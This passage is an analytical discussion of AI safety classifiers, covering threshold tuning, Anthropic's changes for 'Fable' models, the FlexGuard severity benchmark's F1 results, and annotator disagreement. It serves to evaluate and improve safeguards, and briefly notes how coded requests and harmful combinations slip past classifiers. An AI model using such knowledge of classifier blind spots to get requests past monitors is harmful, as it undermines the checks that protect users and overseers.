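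Anthropic's description of the August change fits retraining, but its diagram shows the boundary moving along an unchanged line, as it would if only the threshold had moved. The evidence that more than the threshold changed is stronger for Fable 5.1. Anthropic chose a wider margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, but reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Lowering the threshold on the same predictor can't make it flag fewer requests, so if the traffic is similar, the predictor or the definition must have changed. A change in the definition is at least part of the explanation, since Anthropic now allows users to look for software flaws.

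A developer can measure how a revision affects missed harm by running the same harmful requests through the old and new versions at the thresholds actually used. The test set should include coded requests and harmful combinations, with misses counted separately for each. If harmful combinations make up 5% of the set, a rise in their miss rate from 84% to 98% raises the overall miss rate by only 0.7 percentage points.

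### When the definition of harm becomes stricter

Developers also lower thresholds when a platform decides to forbid more than before. This is a poor way to enforce a stricter rule, because a probability of harm measures how certain the predictor is, not how serious the harm would be. Suppose a platform that used to allow mild insults now bans them. An obviously mild insult may have almost no chance of counting as harmful under the old rule, while an ambiguous request about explosives has a 10% chance. Lowering the threshold would catch the request about explosives long before the insult.

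In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far a new threshold can adapt existing classifiers to different definitions of harm. Their benchmark has 2,000 requests and 2,000 answers, each graded for severity on a five-level scale from benign to extreme. The strict definition covers every grade except benign, the moderate one also excludes low severity, and the loose one covers only high and extreme severity. For each definition, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on separate validation data. The next table shows each classifier's F1 under the strict definition, first with its own verdicts and then with the tuned threshold.

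| Classifier | Requests, own verdicts | Requests, tuned | Answers, own verdicts | Answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 58.0 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| WildGuard | 79.0 | 78.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 59.4 | 66.7 |
| BingoGuard | 81.0 | 81.8 | 69.1 | 74.8 |

Half of the cases are harmful under the strict definition, so a system that flags everything catches every harmful case and is right half the time, which gives an F1 of 66.7. Tuning raises Llama Guard 3's F1 on requests by 18 points, to exactly this value. The best threshold most likely flagged every request, which would make the gain worthless.

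Tuning can also work, as it does for Qwen3Guard, which gains 25 points on requests and ends well above 66.7. Its scores must therefore contain information about mild harms that its loose setting doesn't use. Its built-in strict setting reaches 82.6 without any tuning. On answers, no classifier in the table exceeds 75 after tuning.

Under the moderate definition, tuning the threshold lowers WildGuard's F1 on answers from 77.5 to 54.5, which is again the score that flagging everything would give. A search that maximised F1 should have kept the original threshold, so either the validation data were unrepresentative or the search went wrong. The low score is therefore weak evidence about WildGuard itself.

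Ding and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3Guard's tuned F1 on requests drops by 19.2% in relative terms, or about 16 points, between the strict and loose definitions. Part of this drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of harmful cases, which falls from a half to a quarter. With that change, a classifier that always catches 80% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones would lose 8 points of F1 without becoming any less reliable.

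### Training a score for severity

Their own model, FlexGuard, predicts severity on a scale from 0 to 100. Its default thresholds are 20, 40 and 60 for the strict, moderate and loose definitions. The training scores come from a language model that follows a written scoring guide. If a score conflicts with the original yes/no label, rescaling moves it to between 0 and 40 for a safe example, or between 40 and 100 for an unsafe one. For instance, an example labeled "unsafe" with a score of 10 gets a corrected score of 46.

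With tuned thresholds, FlexGuard's F1 on requests is 84.0 under the strict definition, 83.1 under the moderate one and 78.3 under the loose one. The strict result is only one point above Qwen3Guard's. FlexGuard's main advantage is that one score works for all three definitions.

The researchers also trained the same base model in simpler ways and tuned its thresholds each time:

| Training | Average F1, requests | Average F1, answers |
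|---|---|---|
| Yes/no labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Random scores that match the yes/no labels | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Corrected severity scores | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| Corrected severity scores and reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 80.3 |

The random scores show that a finer scale alone didn't help. Information about severity raised the average by about 13 points, and tuning a threshold on the model trained on yes/no labels couldn't recover that gain. Training on yes/no labels encourages a model to treat mild and extreme harms alike, so its score may no longer distinguish them.

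### How far people agree on borderline cases

All of this assumes that each request has a correct label, but people often disagree about the label near the boundary. On the hateful memes discussed earlier, human annotators matched the reference labels only 84.7% of the time. Many of those memes were meant to be close to the boundary, so disagreement is probably rarer in ordinary traffic.

Ding and colleagues compared language models with people who had labelled 1,000 examples from scratch. The best model agreed with them on 69.9% of requests and 63.2% of answers, compared with 51.8% and 52.8% for GPT-5. Some of the disagreement comes from the models' mistakes, so these figures don't measure how often people disagree with each other. The best model's scores still ranked cases much as people did, with rank correlations above 0.8. This suggests that many disagreements were about how severe a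 case was, not whether it was worse than another. Such disagreements matter most when the disputed grades fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

The benchmark's labels may make agreement look easier than it is. A language model proposed each label with a reason, and annotators checked and corrected it. This raised their pace from about 25 to 90 cases an hour, or 40 seconds per case. People may accept a plausible suggestion where they would have chosen differently on their own. Two annotators looked at every case and a senior annotator settled their differences, so the final labels don't show which cases were contested.

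For a contested request, the ideal score $s^*(x)$ depends on whose judgement counts. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 30% chance of calling a certain kind of request harmful. A majority will call it harmful 16% of the time, but at least one rater will 83% of the time. A developer who trains on majority labels will therefore get a very different predictor from one who treats any objection as harm, even with the same raters. If the developer records all five votes, the predictor can learn the share of raters who object, and the threshold then sets what share is enough to block a request.
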